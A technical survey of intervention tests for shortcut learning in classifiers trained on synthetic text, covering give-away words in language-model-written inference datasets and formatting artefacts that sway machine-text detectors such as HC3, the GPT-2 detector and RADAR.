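# Intervention tests for shortcut learning in classifiers trained on synthetic text, and why several overlapping shortcuts can coexist

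## What a shortcut is and how an intervention test finds one

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", usually based on a score between 0 and 1. To train one, developers collect texts whose labels they already know and run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs match those labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set, which is labelled texts that they kept out of the training. Many developers now have a language model write the labelled texts, since this is faster and cheaper than paying people.

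The core feature is the property that the label should record, such as whether the writer is complaining in the case of a complaint filter. A cue is any feature that predicts the label in the training data, and the core feature is seldom the only one. If the complaints in a dataset happen to be longer than the other messages, length is also a cue, and nothing in the training procedure favours the core feature over length. Length is then an artefact, which is a cue that predicts the label only because of how somebody produced the data. An artefact is a shortcut if a trained model uses it for its predictions.

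The term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under other conditions. In the paper's toy example, a neural network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on a test set with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance on pictures where position no longer distinguishes stars from moons, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. At least three rules (shape, number of white pixels, position) fit both the training pictures and the first test set, so no score on that test set could have shown which rule the network followed.

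Test sets usually have this problem because developers split one collection at random, so the collection's artefacts end up in both the training and test sets. Adding more test texts of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of how well the shortcut works.

### How synthetic text acquires artefacts

The easiest way to get labelled text from a language model is to name the label in the prompt. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025), a study of how to trace synthetic data in finished applications, lists prompts that do this. For film reviews, a single template had a slot for the label. For email, one prompt had the model act as a person about to send a message, and the other as a person about to send a spam message. The two email prompts differ by one word, but that word can change whatever the generator associates with spam, including tone, length and punctuation. Some of those changes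 belong to the core feature and some do not, and the finished dataset contains no record of which.

Generators also have fixed habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) counted a few of them in 200 responses per model. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered step headings in every response, about seven times each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its responses. A habit that appears equally often under every label doesn't help predict the label. It becomes an artefact if one model writes one class and people or another model write the other, or if only one class's prompt triggers it.

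Some wording comes straight from the prompt. The best-studied case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of annotation artefacts in crowd-written datasets for this task, and traced some of the words that gave away the label to the example in the workers' guidelines. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave nearly the same instructions to language models. Two of the words that marked a neutral hypothesis in Llama 2's output, "Someone" and "catch", appeared in the prompt's example of one.

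The last route is through the source and formatting of the texts rather than the writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined collections of scientific abstracts, some written by people and some by language models. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the generated ones had come from an API as one unbroken block. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space but only 2% of the machine abstracts did, so checking for a double space classifies them with about 99% accuracy. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, describes a general pattern in which human texts come from platforms and machine texts from generation channels, so source, genre and formatting can each stand in for the class. In Kirichenko's own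 Russian corpus, the source identifier alone separated the two classes perfectly in the median test split.

Some unwanted cues reflect real tendencies and so are not artefacts in this sense. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that sampling induces from those that already hold in the world, such as waterbirds appearing in front of water more often than landbirds do. Similarly, real complaints may well be somewhat longer than real thank-you notes. If a generator makes complaints twice as long as thank-you notes, it adds an artefact to a true tendency, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

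### Three questions and the evidence for each

Three questions about a shortcut each need their own evidence: whether the artefact is in the data, whether the model uses it, and whether that use causes errors where the correlation breaks. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

The standard way to check the data for shortcuts is with a surface-feature classifier, a simple model that receives only features such as length or punctuation rates, not the words themselves. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied one with six features to a set of benchmarks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark of accurate and hallucinated answers, it reached an AUC of 0.973. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.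 This result is strong evidence that HaluEval contains a shortcut, but it is not evidence that any particular hallucination detector uses it, a limit that Voznyuk and Grabovoy stress for their own surface-feature classifier.

In an intervention test, the tester deliberately changes a suspected cue and measures the change in the model's output to find out whether the model uses the cue. The test is needed because a cue can be associated with a label in the data without the model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched MultiNLI, a large inference dataset, for surface patterns associated with a label. One was a premise with "always" or "every" paired with a hypothesis with "never" or "no". Its odds ratio was 10.01, meaning that the odds of the associated label were about ten times as high with the pattern as without it. Yet their tests did not confirm that either of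 the two models they trained on the data, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on the pattern.

A shortcut causes errors only on texts where the cue no longer goes with the label. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted the word "honestly" in restaurant and business reviews, more often in those with higher ratings, and then built a second test set with the pattern reversed. BERT's accuracy in predicting the rating fell from 63% to 36%. Because they had planted the cue themselves, there is little doubt about what caused the fall. The cause is usually less clear with naturally occurring data, because a new collection differs from the old one in topic, vocabulary and much else, so a fall in accuracy does not identify the shortcut behind it. Stable accuracy does not rule out a shortcut either, since the correlation may still hold in the new texts.

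### The causal picture

In synthetic data the label comes first. The developer picks a label, the label determines the prompt, and the generator turns the prompt into a text. That text has some core content C (a grievance) and some artefact A (extra length), and both descend from the label Y:

Y → C and Y → A, with the classifier's score f depending on C, on A, or on both.

C and A have a common cause, so they occur together, and a tester can't tell from ordinary test texts which of them drives the score. In an intervention, the tester sets A by hand and leaves C alone, so the common cause no longer determines A. If the score changes, then either A or something else the edit changed affects it.

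Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalized this reasoning in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. X(a) denotes the text as it would have been with the attribute set to a and everything else fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′. A text and its edited version form one such pair if the edit changes only the attribute. Different scores on a single pair refute invariance, but equal scores on any number of pairs don't prove it, because another pair could still score differently. In the paper's diagrams, the attribute correlates with the label through a common cause or through selection of the data. Using a separate prompt for each label adds a direct route.

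They also derive a check that needs no edits. Where the label causes the text, an invariant classifier's score must be statistically independent of the attribute among texts with the same label, so long and short complaints should get the same distribution of scores. Passing this check is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Failing it can also mislead, because if longer complaints list more grievances, the score will rise with length even in a classifier that ignores length. These weaknesses are a reason to test with edits instead.

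### Kinds of intervention

The crudest intervention deletes part of the input. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on SNLI, the best-known inference dataset, and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with 34 to 35% for always guessing the most common label. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so most of that success must come from artefacts. But because this was a new classifier, its success again shows only that the data contain artefacts, not that models reading both sentences use them. To test such models, they split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had been right. Three models that read both sentences scored 92 to 93% on the examples it got right and 69 to 73% on the rest. That suggests the models use the artefacts but doesn't prove it, because the second group may be harder for other reasons too.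 A tester can also delete part of the input to a model that is already trained, but the model then receives texts unlike any in its training data.

Editing one cue takes more care. The tester makes a counterfactual edit, a version of the text in which the cue differs but the correct label stays the same, and compares the classifier's scores on the original and edited texts. A validator, which may be a person, a program or another model, has to check that the label did stay the same. Ravuru and Srivastava used one language model to remove a pattern, a program to confirm that it was gone, and a second language model to confirm that the meaning was preserved. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. The method's main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that no edit holds every other property of a text fixed.

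Testing two cues requires a 2 × 2 grid of texts with both cues, neither, and each one alone. If s(c, a) is the mean score with the core feature present or absent (c = 1 or 0) and the artefact present or absent (a = 1 or 0), the artefact's effect is s(1, 1) − s(1, 0) in complaints and s(0, 1) − s(0, 0) in other messages. These effects can differ a good deal. For example, length may raise a classifier's "complaint" score only when the text also contains a grievance, and a test that edits only complaints would miss this. Geirhos and colleagues include a related test among their recommendations, using pictures in which two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The grid works equally well for two artefacts and can show whether a model relies on them jointly.

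A developer can also intervene on the dataset instead of the text, by removing or reversing the artefact, training a fresh model and comparing it with the old one. The comparison shows how such data affects training, but it is only indirect evidence about the model already in use. Changing the dataset can also create a new artefact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that dropping every contradiction with the word "no" leaves that word mostly in the other two classes, so it now predicts that an example is not a contradiction.

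Finally, a tester can change the model's internals instead of the text or data. One method, LEACE, erases the directions in the model's activations that carry a given feature. When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE on BERT to erase the patterns they had confirmed, accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 percentage points, so the erased directions presumably carried other information besides the shortcuts.

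### Measuring the effect, with a placebo

Two numbers summarise most intervention tests. The score shift is the average change in the model's score for a label after the edit. With n texts, originals x and edited versions x′, and counting a fall as positive,

score shift = (1/n) Σ [s(x) − s(x′)].

Here s is either a probability p or its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The choice matters when p is near 0 or 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is the same size in probability as a fall from 0.55 to 0.51, but about ten times as large in log-odds (1.65 against 0.16). The flip rate is the share of decisions that the edit reverses, and it depends on the score threshold used to make the decision.

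The score shift and the flip rate both include the effect of editing itself, because an edited text may read less smoothly or be unusual input for the model in some way unrelated to the cue. A placebo edit is an edit of the same kind and size that should not matter, and subtracting its effect gives the net score shift or net flip rate. Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped machine-written texts to match the formatting of human ones. For the placebo, they re-wrapped the same texts to match the formatting of machine ones, with the same software and the same words. If a placebo is gentler than the real edit, the subtraction removes too little and the net figure is too high.

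In an invented example, a company trains a complaint filter on messages written by a language model. The complaints average 140 words and the other messages average 60. A tester takes 200 of the complaints and cuts the padding (greetings, order history, thanks) until they are about 60 words long, keeping every grievance. For the placebo, the tester instead replaces the padding with different padding of the same length.

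| Version of the 200 complaints (invented) | Mean complaint score | Fall from original | Net of placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | – | – |
| Placebo: padding replaced, length kept | 0.86 | 0.05 | – |
| Padding cut, grievance kept | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Second half of the message cut | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Shortening lowers the mean score by 0.29. The placebo accounts for 0.05 of that, leaving a net shift of 0.24. The mean shift does not determine the flip rate. Suppose every message began at 0.91 and the threshold is 0.5. If all of them fell to 0.62, no decision would change. If about 36% fell to 0.10 and the others stayed at 0.91, the mean would again be 0.62, but the filter would miss more than a third of the complaints.

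The net shift in the last row is misleading if shortening the messages also removes some of the grievances. Here the tester cuts off the second half of each message and gets a net shift of 0.47, nearly double the earlier 0.24. Suppose the grievance was in the second half of 40% of the messages. Those messages now contain only a greeting and an order number, and the filter correctly scores them at 0.05 because they are no longer complaints. The other 60% still average 0.62, so the overall average is 0.39. Once a validator removes the messages that lost their grievance, the net shift returns to 0.24, provided the placebo score for the remaining messages is still 0.86.

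Even the careful edit can change two cues at once. Suppose the padding often included a stock phrase, "I am writing to express my disappointment", that the generator seldom used elsewhere. Cutting the padding would then remove the phrase as well as shorten the complaint. If the placebo padding keeps the phrase, the 0.24 is the combined effect of length and phrase. If it drops the phrase, the 0.05 includes part of the phrase's effect. To separate the two effects, the tester needs long and short complaints, each with and without the phrase.

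## Inference datasets written by language models: many give-away words at once

Natural language inference is a convenient task for finding artefacts because the hypothesis alone should not reveal the label. For example, "Two women are swimming in a pool" contradicts the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" but would be entailed by a premise about two women swimming lengths. The hypothesis-only test, which Gururangan and colleagues used, deletes the premise.

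In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also from 2018, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets. Their classifier got 69% right on SNLI, against 34% for guessing, but did no better than guessing on four of the ten. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where crowd workers had written a hypothesis for each label. That can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also beat guessing by 21 points on a dataset that a program had converted from another task.

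The same paper introduced a simple measure of how much a single word gives away. For a word w and a label l,

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

which is the share of the word's appearances that fall under that label. A word that tells nothing scores about 0.33 for each of three equally common labels. Proebsting and Poliak later called a word a give-away if it reached 0.8 for one of them.

### The crowd workers' instructions, given to language models

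SNLI's developers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three other captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70b and Mistral 7b the same instructions, adding only a fixed output format. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, which made 133,629 training pairs per model, plus 6,525 for evaluation. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama 2's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% of SNLI's. They dropped a fourth generator, PaLM 2, after agreeing with 77% of its labels.

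A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 72% right on SNLI and 86 to 96% on the generated datasets. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), reports all the accuracies, including those for classifiers tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on.

| Hypothesis-only BERT trained on | Tested on SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
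|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

On all three generated datasets, the classifier matched the labels slightly more often than the two authors did, even though the authors had read both sentences. The margins are only about two percentage points and 300 pairs is a small sample, so the exact figures matter little. A plausible reason for the pattern is that the labels record what the prompt requested, which the generator did not always deliver (the authors agreed with only 70% of Mistral's entailment labels). A classifier can learn the wording associated with a request even when the sentence does not meet it.

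The classifiers also transfer, scoring 68 to 81% when trained on one generator's hypotheses and tested on another's, so the generators must share some cues. The SNLI classifier did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own, which suggests that GPT-4 produced the crowd workers' artefacts in a more regular form. SNLI may have been in GPT-4's training data, but the two sets of hypotheses had little word overlap, and the paper's review of thousands of examples found different content rather than paraphrases. A harder problem for the comparison is that the crowd workers and the models all got the same instructions and worked examples, so some of the transfer may come from the prompt rather than from any habit they share.

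Proebsting and Poliak also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word separately and ignore word order. Given only the ten most informative words, these classifiers got over 60% accuracy on every generated dataset, while the one for SNLI barely beat guessing.

### Which words give the label away

The paper lists the ten most frequent give-away words for each label in each dataset, and several words appear in more than one list. Each cell in the table below gives p(l|w) followed by the word's frequency. A dash means only that the word is not in that dataset's top ten.

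| Word | Label | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | entailment | – | 0.93 (2,390) | 0.87 (1,055) | 0.97 (8,182) |
| There | entailment | – | – | 0.99 (16,707) | 0.86 (3,794) |
| activity | entailment | 0.83 (47) | 0.83 (1,412) | – | 0.97 (1,250) |
| friends | neutral | – | – | 0.95 (1,499) | 0.94 (3,439) |
| sleeping | contradiction | 0.84 (1,747) | 0.82 (1,371) | – | 0.91 (2,326) |
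| couch | contradiction | 0.81 (477) | – | 0.91 (2,330) | – |

Give-away words in text written by people are about as reliable as those in text written by language models, but they are much rarer, which explains the ten-word result. The most frequent give-away word for entailment in SNLI is "Humans", which occurs 128 times. In GPT-4's text it is "person", which occurs 11,764 times.

Some of these words predict the label for a legitimate reason. A vague statement is more likely to follow from a caption than a detailed one, so "person" and "activity" would be associated with entailment in any well-constructed dataset. Other words, such as "The" and "There", predict the label even though they have no bearing on whether one sentence follows from another. By a rough calculation from the word counts, about 70% of Mistral's contradictions contain the capitalised word "The", and over a third of its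 entailments contain "There".

Both words begin example sentences in the prompt. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the prompt gives "There are animals outdoors" as the true alternative, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. "There", "outdoors", "catch", "sitting" and "couch" became give-aways for the matching label in at least one generated dataset. (Proebsting and Poliak also count Llama 2's "Someone" as copied, but the prompt they print has only "Some puppies".) Copying is a likely explanation, since language models often reuse features of their prompts, though "outdoors" is also an obvious word for describing a photo of hikers. Generating the data again with different examples would test this explanation. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and left variations to future work.

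### Two cues in one phrase

The most frequent give-aways for contradiction in GPT-4's data are "swimming" (0.92, 16,281 times) and "pool" (0.91, 14,638 times). They usually occur together, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. That is over a fifth of its contradictions, and the phrase accounts for about two thirds or more of all uses of "pool". Mistral's "sitting" and "bench" form a similar pair, and Llama 2's "signing" and "autographs" probably do too.

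Deleting either word would therefore leave the other in place. This is an inference from the word tables, since Proebsting and Poliak did not test such a deletion, but a small calculation shows how it could mislead a tester. Suppose a classifier works like Naive Bayes, decides only between contradiction and everything else, and starts with a 0.33 probability of contradiction. "Swimming" alone raises that probability to 0.92, "pool" alone raises it to 0.91, and the two together raise it to 0.996. Deleting one of the two words would lower the probability only to 0.91 or 0.92.

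| Words left in the hypothesis | Probability of contradiction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| swimming, pool | 0.996 | 5.4 |
| swimming | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| pool | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| neither | 0.33 | −0.7 |

Removing both "swimming" and "pool" lowers the probability by 0.66, but changing only "pool" to "lake" shifts the score by less than 0.08 and gives a flip rate of zero. Changing only "swimming" to "standing" gives nearly the same result. A tester who changes one word at a time may therefore conclude that neither matters much. Log-odds are more informative here, because each deletion lowers them by about 3 and the two together lower them by about 6. This additivity is specific to Naive Bayes. A neural classifier might rely on only one of the two words, or on the phrase as a unit, and distinguishing these possibilities requires testing all four combinations of the words being present or absent.

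### Does a model that reads both sentences use these words?

None of this shows that a model uses these words when it is also given the premise, and the same limit applies to the results from Gururangan and colleagues' classifier. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, repeats this warning.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI by editing the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed. They chose examples that either a hypothesis-only model or a model that only counts words and short phrases had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the original premise has a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. The edited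 premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so it entails the same hypothesis. One author made the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answer. A model that relies only on the hypothesis will give the same label as before and get the edited example wrong.

RoBERTa, trained on both sentences, mostly changed its answer. On 50 edited examples for each of the six possible label changes, it got 76 to 90% right for five of the changes but only 42% for neutral to entailment. The paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70% is incorrect for this last case. RoBERTa also got about 75% right on another 300 edited examples, from a related task in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

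These results are reassuring, but it is unclear how far they extend. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) asked the same question with more tasks and datasets, and found that some models trained on the full input do rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data. The models in Ravuru and Srivastava's edit tests were trained on human-written hypotheses, as was Srikanth and Rudinger's. On SNLI, their hypothesis-only model got 70% and the full one 91%, so reading the premise helped a lot. On GPT-4's version, a classifier gets 96% from the hypothesis alone, so a model trained on that data gains much less from learning to use the premise, at most four points. Proebsting and Poliak cite Srikanth and Rudinger's result and say that it is unclear how much the artefacts in their own datasets harm a model.

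The premise edit would be easy to apply to such a model. A tester would keep the hypothesis "Two women are swimming in a pool", write a new premise about two women swimming in a pool, and check whether the model still answers "contradiction".

### Cues that neither sentence shows alone

A low hypothesis-only score is even easier to overinterpret. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI that is trivial to solve but passes the hypothesis-only test perfectly. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the two words together determine the label.

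| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label, but a model that sees both can reach 100% accuracy without understanding any English. If the code words were the dataset's only artefact, neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only test would detect it.

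Real data contain milder versions. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model now solved 15% of the examples that had been too hard with the hypothesis alone. Given the noun "camera", for instance, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, and the most similar training examples had children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues regard the added noun as useless to a human reader. That seems a little strong, since the noun gives some information about the scene, and part of the 15% may reflect weak but legitimate evidence.

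Developers still take a low score to mean that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21 to 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artefacts. The scores are good evidence that the tested models found no usable cue in the hypothesis, but they provide no evidence about cues that span both sentences.

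A test can also fail to find an artefact because it is too weak. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a system trained mostly on synthetic Portuguese legal messages. The system's developers require that a surface-feature classifier predict the labels no better than it does when the labels are shuffled. They also plant artefacts to check that the classifier can detect them. This makes a negative result more credible for the features they chose, but it can't reveal an artefact in a feature that the classifier never receives.

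### Newer generators

Proebsting and Poliak's generators date from 2023, and nobody appears to have directly repeated their experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models will certainly use particular words at different rates, and the accuracies may differ too. De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Math Natural Language Inference* that current models are less prone than the previous generation to answer from the hypothesis alone on their mathematical sentences. But this finding concerns how models solve inference problems, not the text they write, and the generated part of the data again came from GPT-4.

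The closest recent evidence comes from search. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which a model must find a version of a maths problem that Gemini-3-flash has reworded. They trained the same small model on two sets of 6,145 examples, one written by Qwen3-32B using the benchmark's own prompt and the other produced by an algebra program. On the benchmark's easy tier, the model trained on Qwen3-32B's set ranked the right document first for 62% of queries, compared with 17% for the model trained on the algebra program's set. Replacing the algebra program's rewordings with ones that a language model wrote under two unrelated prompts recovered 30 and 22 points of that 45-point difference. Rewordings made by translating into another language and back recovered fewer than two.

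So half to two thirds of the advantage came from training on text written by a language model, even one from a different company and under a different prompt. Proebsting and Poliak used one prompt for all their generators, so they could not separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of language-model authorship. The advantage also shrank to under 10 points on problems that human authors had printed in two languages. Search has no entailment labels and the study did not look for give-away words, so it can't show whether a newer generator would still write "swimming in a pool" 10,000 times. But it suggests that newer generators probably still leave shared marks that a model can learn.

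## Detectors of machine-written text: changing the formatting and keeping the words

A detector of machine-written text is a classifier whose core feature is authorship, meaning whether a person or a language model wrote the text. Its training data usually pairs human-written texts with model-generated texts on the same topics. Formatting is one of the easiest to test of the cues that can stand in for authorship in such data, because a tester can change it without changing the words.

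### Where the line breaks came from

Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten sets of English scientific texts (abstracts, peer reviews and paper introductions) from six public resources. Their surface-feature classifier is a logistic regression on 27 features. Four measure size, such as the number of characters, and four describe vocabulary, such as average word length and the share of words that occur only once. Ten are rates of punctuation marks. Four formatting features cover line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and typographic dashes. The other five cover features such as digits, capitals and LaTeX commands (typesetting codes).

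This classifier's macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the two classes, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997 across the ten sets. On a balanced test set, giving every text the same label scores 0.333 (0.667 on one class and zero on the other), and tossing a coin scores about 0.5. The classifier scored 0.951 to 0.997 on the three sets of abstracts from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, mainly because only the human abstracts had kept their line breaks. The four formatting features alone separate the classes with an AUC of 0.996.

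All three sets descend from one dataset, so these three results are not independent. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 human abstracts from a corpus on the data-sharing site Kaggle and had language models write matching ones from the titles. They warned that simple artefacts such as repeated line breaks could help detectors, but they were concerned with the machine texts, and the breaks stayed in the human ones. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute the breaks to PDF extraction. The breaks may instead have already been in the Kaggle corpus, but the tests below work the same way in either case.

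Cleaning a dataset can also create an artefact. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of human and generated social media posts about disasters, removed user mentions that occurred only in the generated posts but left the retweet marker in front of each mention. As a result, 10.8% of the generated posts contain a retweet marker with no name after it, and none of the human posts do.

### Building the edited texts

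To test whether existing detectors use these cues, Voznyuk and Grabovoy made "format counterfactuals", edits that change only a text's formatting. The procedure has six steps.

1. Sample 500 human and 500 machine texts from each of the ten sets.
2. Measure a formatting profile for each class in each set: the distribution of line lengths, how often a double space separates two sentences, and the rates of curly quotation marks and typographic dashes.
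3. Strip the formatting from every text, so that all of them start from the same plain form.
4. Impose the human profile on one copy and the machine profile on another. With lines of about 76 characters, an abstract of 1,200 characters becomes some 16 lines.
5. Check by program that every letter and digit is still there and in the same order.
6. Run the detector on the original, the stripped text and both re-formatted versions, which makes 40,000 scores per detector.

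The program in the fifth step can serve as the only validator because re-wrapping a text does not change who wrote it. An edit that replaced words would need a more careful check.

For a machine text, the human profile is the real edit and the machine profile is the placebo. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report two measures. Their Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) is a flip rate that counts only decisions that were correct to begin with. Let T be the set of machine texts that the detector labels correctly before the edit. For a profile P,

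ARS(P) = (number of texts in T that the detector labels "human" after profile P) / |T|,

and the net score is

ARS_net = ARS(human profile) − ARS(machine profile).

The net score shift uses all n machine texts in the sample, whether or not the detector got them right:

net score shift = (1/n) Σ [s(x_M) − s(x_H)].

Here s is the detector's probability that a machine wrote the text, x_M is the version with the machine profile, and x_H is the version with the human profile. The score of the original text cancels because both changes start from it.

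Restricting the ARS to correct decisions makes it larger than the effect on machine texts in general. Its denominator leaves out the machine texts that the detector already classified as human, which the edit cannot flip to "human". The remaining texts are also unrepresentative because, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy note, the texts that a weak detector classifies correctly were the most machine-like to start with.

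The ARS also counts movement in one direction only. If re-formatting moves a detector's scores up and down at random, some texts in T will cross the threshold to "human", but texts that cross the other way were never in T and so are not counted. The ARS is then positive even though the average score has not changed. Subtracting the placebo result removes this bias only if the placebo disturbs the text as much as the real edit does. In the arXiv sets the placebo probably disturbs the text less, because an abstract that was one unbroken block remains one after receiving the machine profile.

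### Three public detectors

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three publicly downloadable detectors. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) introduced HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and the first detector, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on HC3. The second, the GPT-2 detector, is also a fine-tuned RoBERTa, but its machine-written training texts came from GPT-2, a much older model than ChatGPT. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained the third, RADAR, jointly with a paraphrasing model that rewrites machine texts to evade detection.

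| Detector (mean over the three arXiv sets) | Machine abstracts labelled correctly | ARS_net | Net score shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 38% | 0.485 | 0.225 |
| GPT-2 detector | 44% | 0.307 | 0.132 |
| RADAR | 27% | 0.115 | −0.004 |

The HC3 detector is clearly sensitive to formatting. On the individual arXiv sets, giving machine abstracts the human formatting profile reverses a net 42 to 58% of the detector's correct decisions on them, and the net score shift is 0.20 to 0.27.

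According to the paper's abstract, however, re-wrapping reverses 20 to 27% of a public detector's correct decisions. In the full results, that range is the net score shift, which is the average change in probability over all machine abstracts, not a share of decisions. The abstract's figure is therefore about half the actual reversal rate. Counting flips as a share of all machine abstracts doesn't produce the abstract's figure either, because the detector labelled 38% of them correctly and 48.5% of those flipped, which gives about 18%.

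The ARS can mislead, as RADAR's results show. RADAR's ARS_net of 0.115 suggests some reliance on formatting, but its mean score doesn't change. Random movement of the kind described above would produce this pattern. Across the ten sets, RADAR's ARS_net also rises with how well formatting separates the classes (a rank correlation of 0.81), while its net score shift does not (−0.10). The net score shift is therefore the safer measure for comparing detectors, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy themselves advise against using the ARS to rank detectors whose accuracy differs greatly.

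A separate benchmark, *RAID* (2024), includes an attack that inserts extra spaces at random between words. With the threshold set so that 5% of human texts are wrongly flagged, the attack cut the accuracy of the larger GPT-2 detector from 56.7% to 40.1%, and RADAR's from 70.9% to 66.1%. These results also suggest that formatting changes affect the GPT-2 detector more than RADAR, but they are weaker evidence for the size of either effect, because RAID has no placebo and scattered spaces are not the same as line breaks.

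### A dataset with the cue reversed

Results on IDMGSP, one of the ten sets, suggest that the human profile's larger effect on other sets is not simply due to its being a more disruptive edit. IDMGSP is a collection of paper introductions in which line breaks occur mostly in the machine texts, so here the machine profile, which serves as the placebo, adds them. If the HC3 detector's score depends on line breaks, the machine profile should do more damage than the human profile on this set. It flips 41.8% of the correct decisions on machine texts, compared with 7.9% for the human profile.

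| Set (HC3 detector) | ARS_net | Net score shift |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts, mean of three sets | 0.485 | 0.225 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.127 | 0.042 |
| GPABench2, physics abstracts | 0.079 | 0.031 |
| CHEAT, engineering abstracts | −0.016 | −0.010 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | −0.339 | −0.171 |

The 95% confidence interval for the shift on IDMGSP is −0.206 to −0.138, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. CHEAT is a different kind of control because its two classes have nearly the same formatting. The two profiles therefore change a text in nearly the same way, and the shift is indistinguishable from zero.

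The reversal rules out any explanation that depends on which profile is called "human", but it does not show how the detector became sensitive to formatting. The HC3 detector was trained on answers to questions, not on the arXiv abstracts. It may have picked up a similar artefact from those answers, or hard-wrapped text may be unlike the ChatGPT answers it learned to recognise. Its developers ran a check for shortcuts that covered wording but not layout. When they deleted every sentence containing a tell-tale phrase such as "AI assistant" or "Nope", the F1 score of a version trained on full answers fell only from 99.82% to 99.72%.

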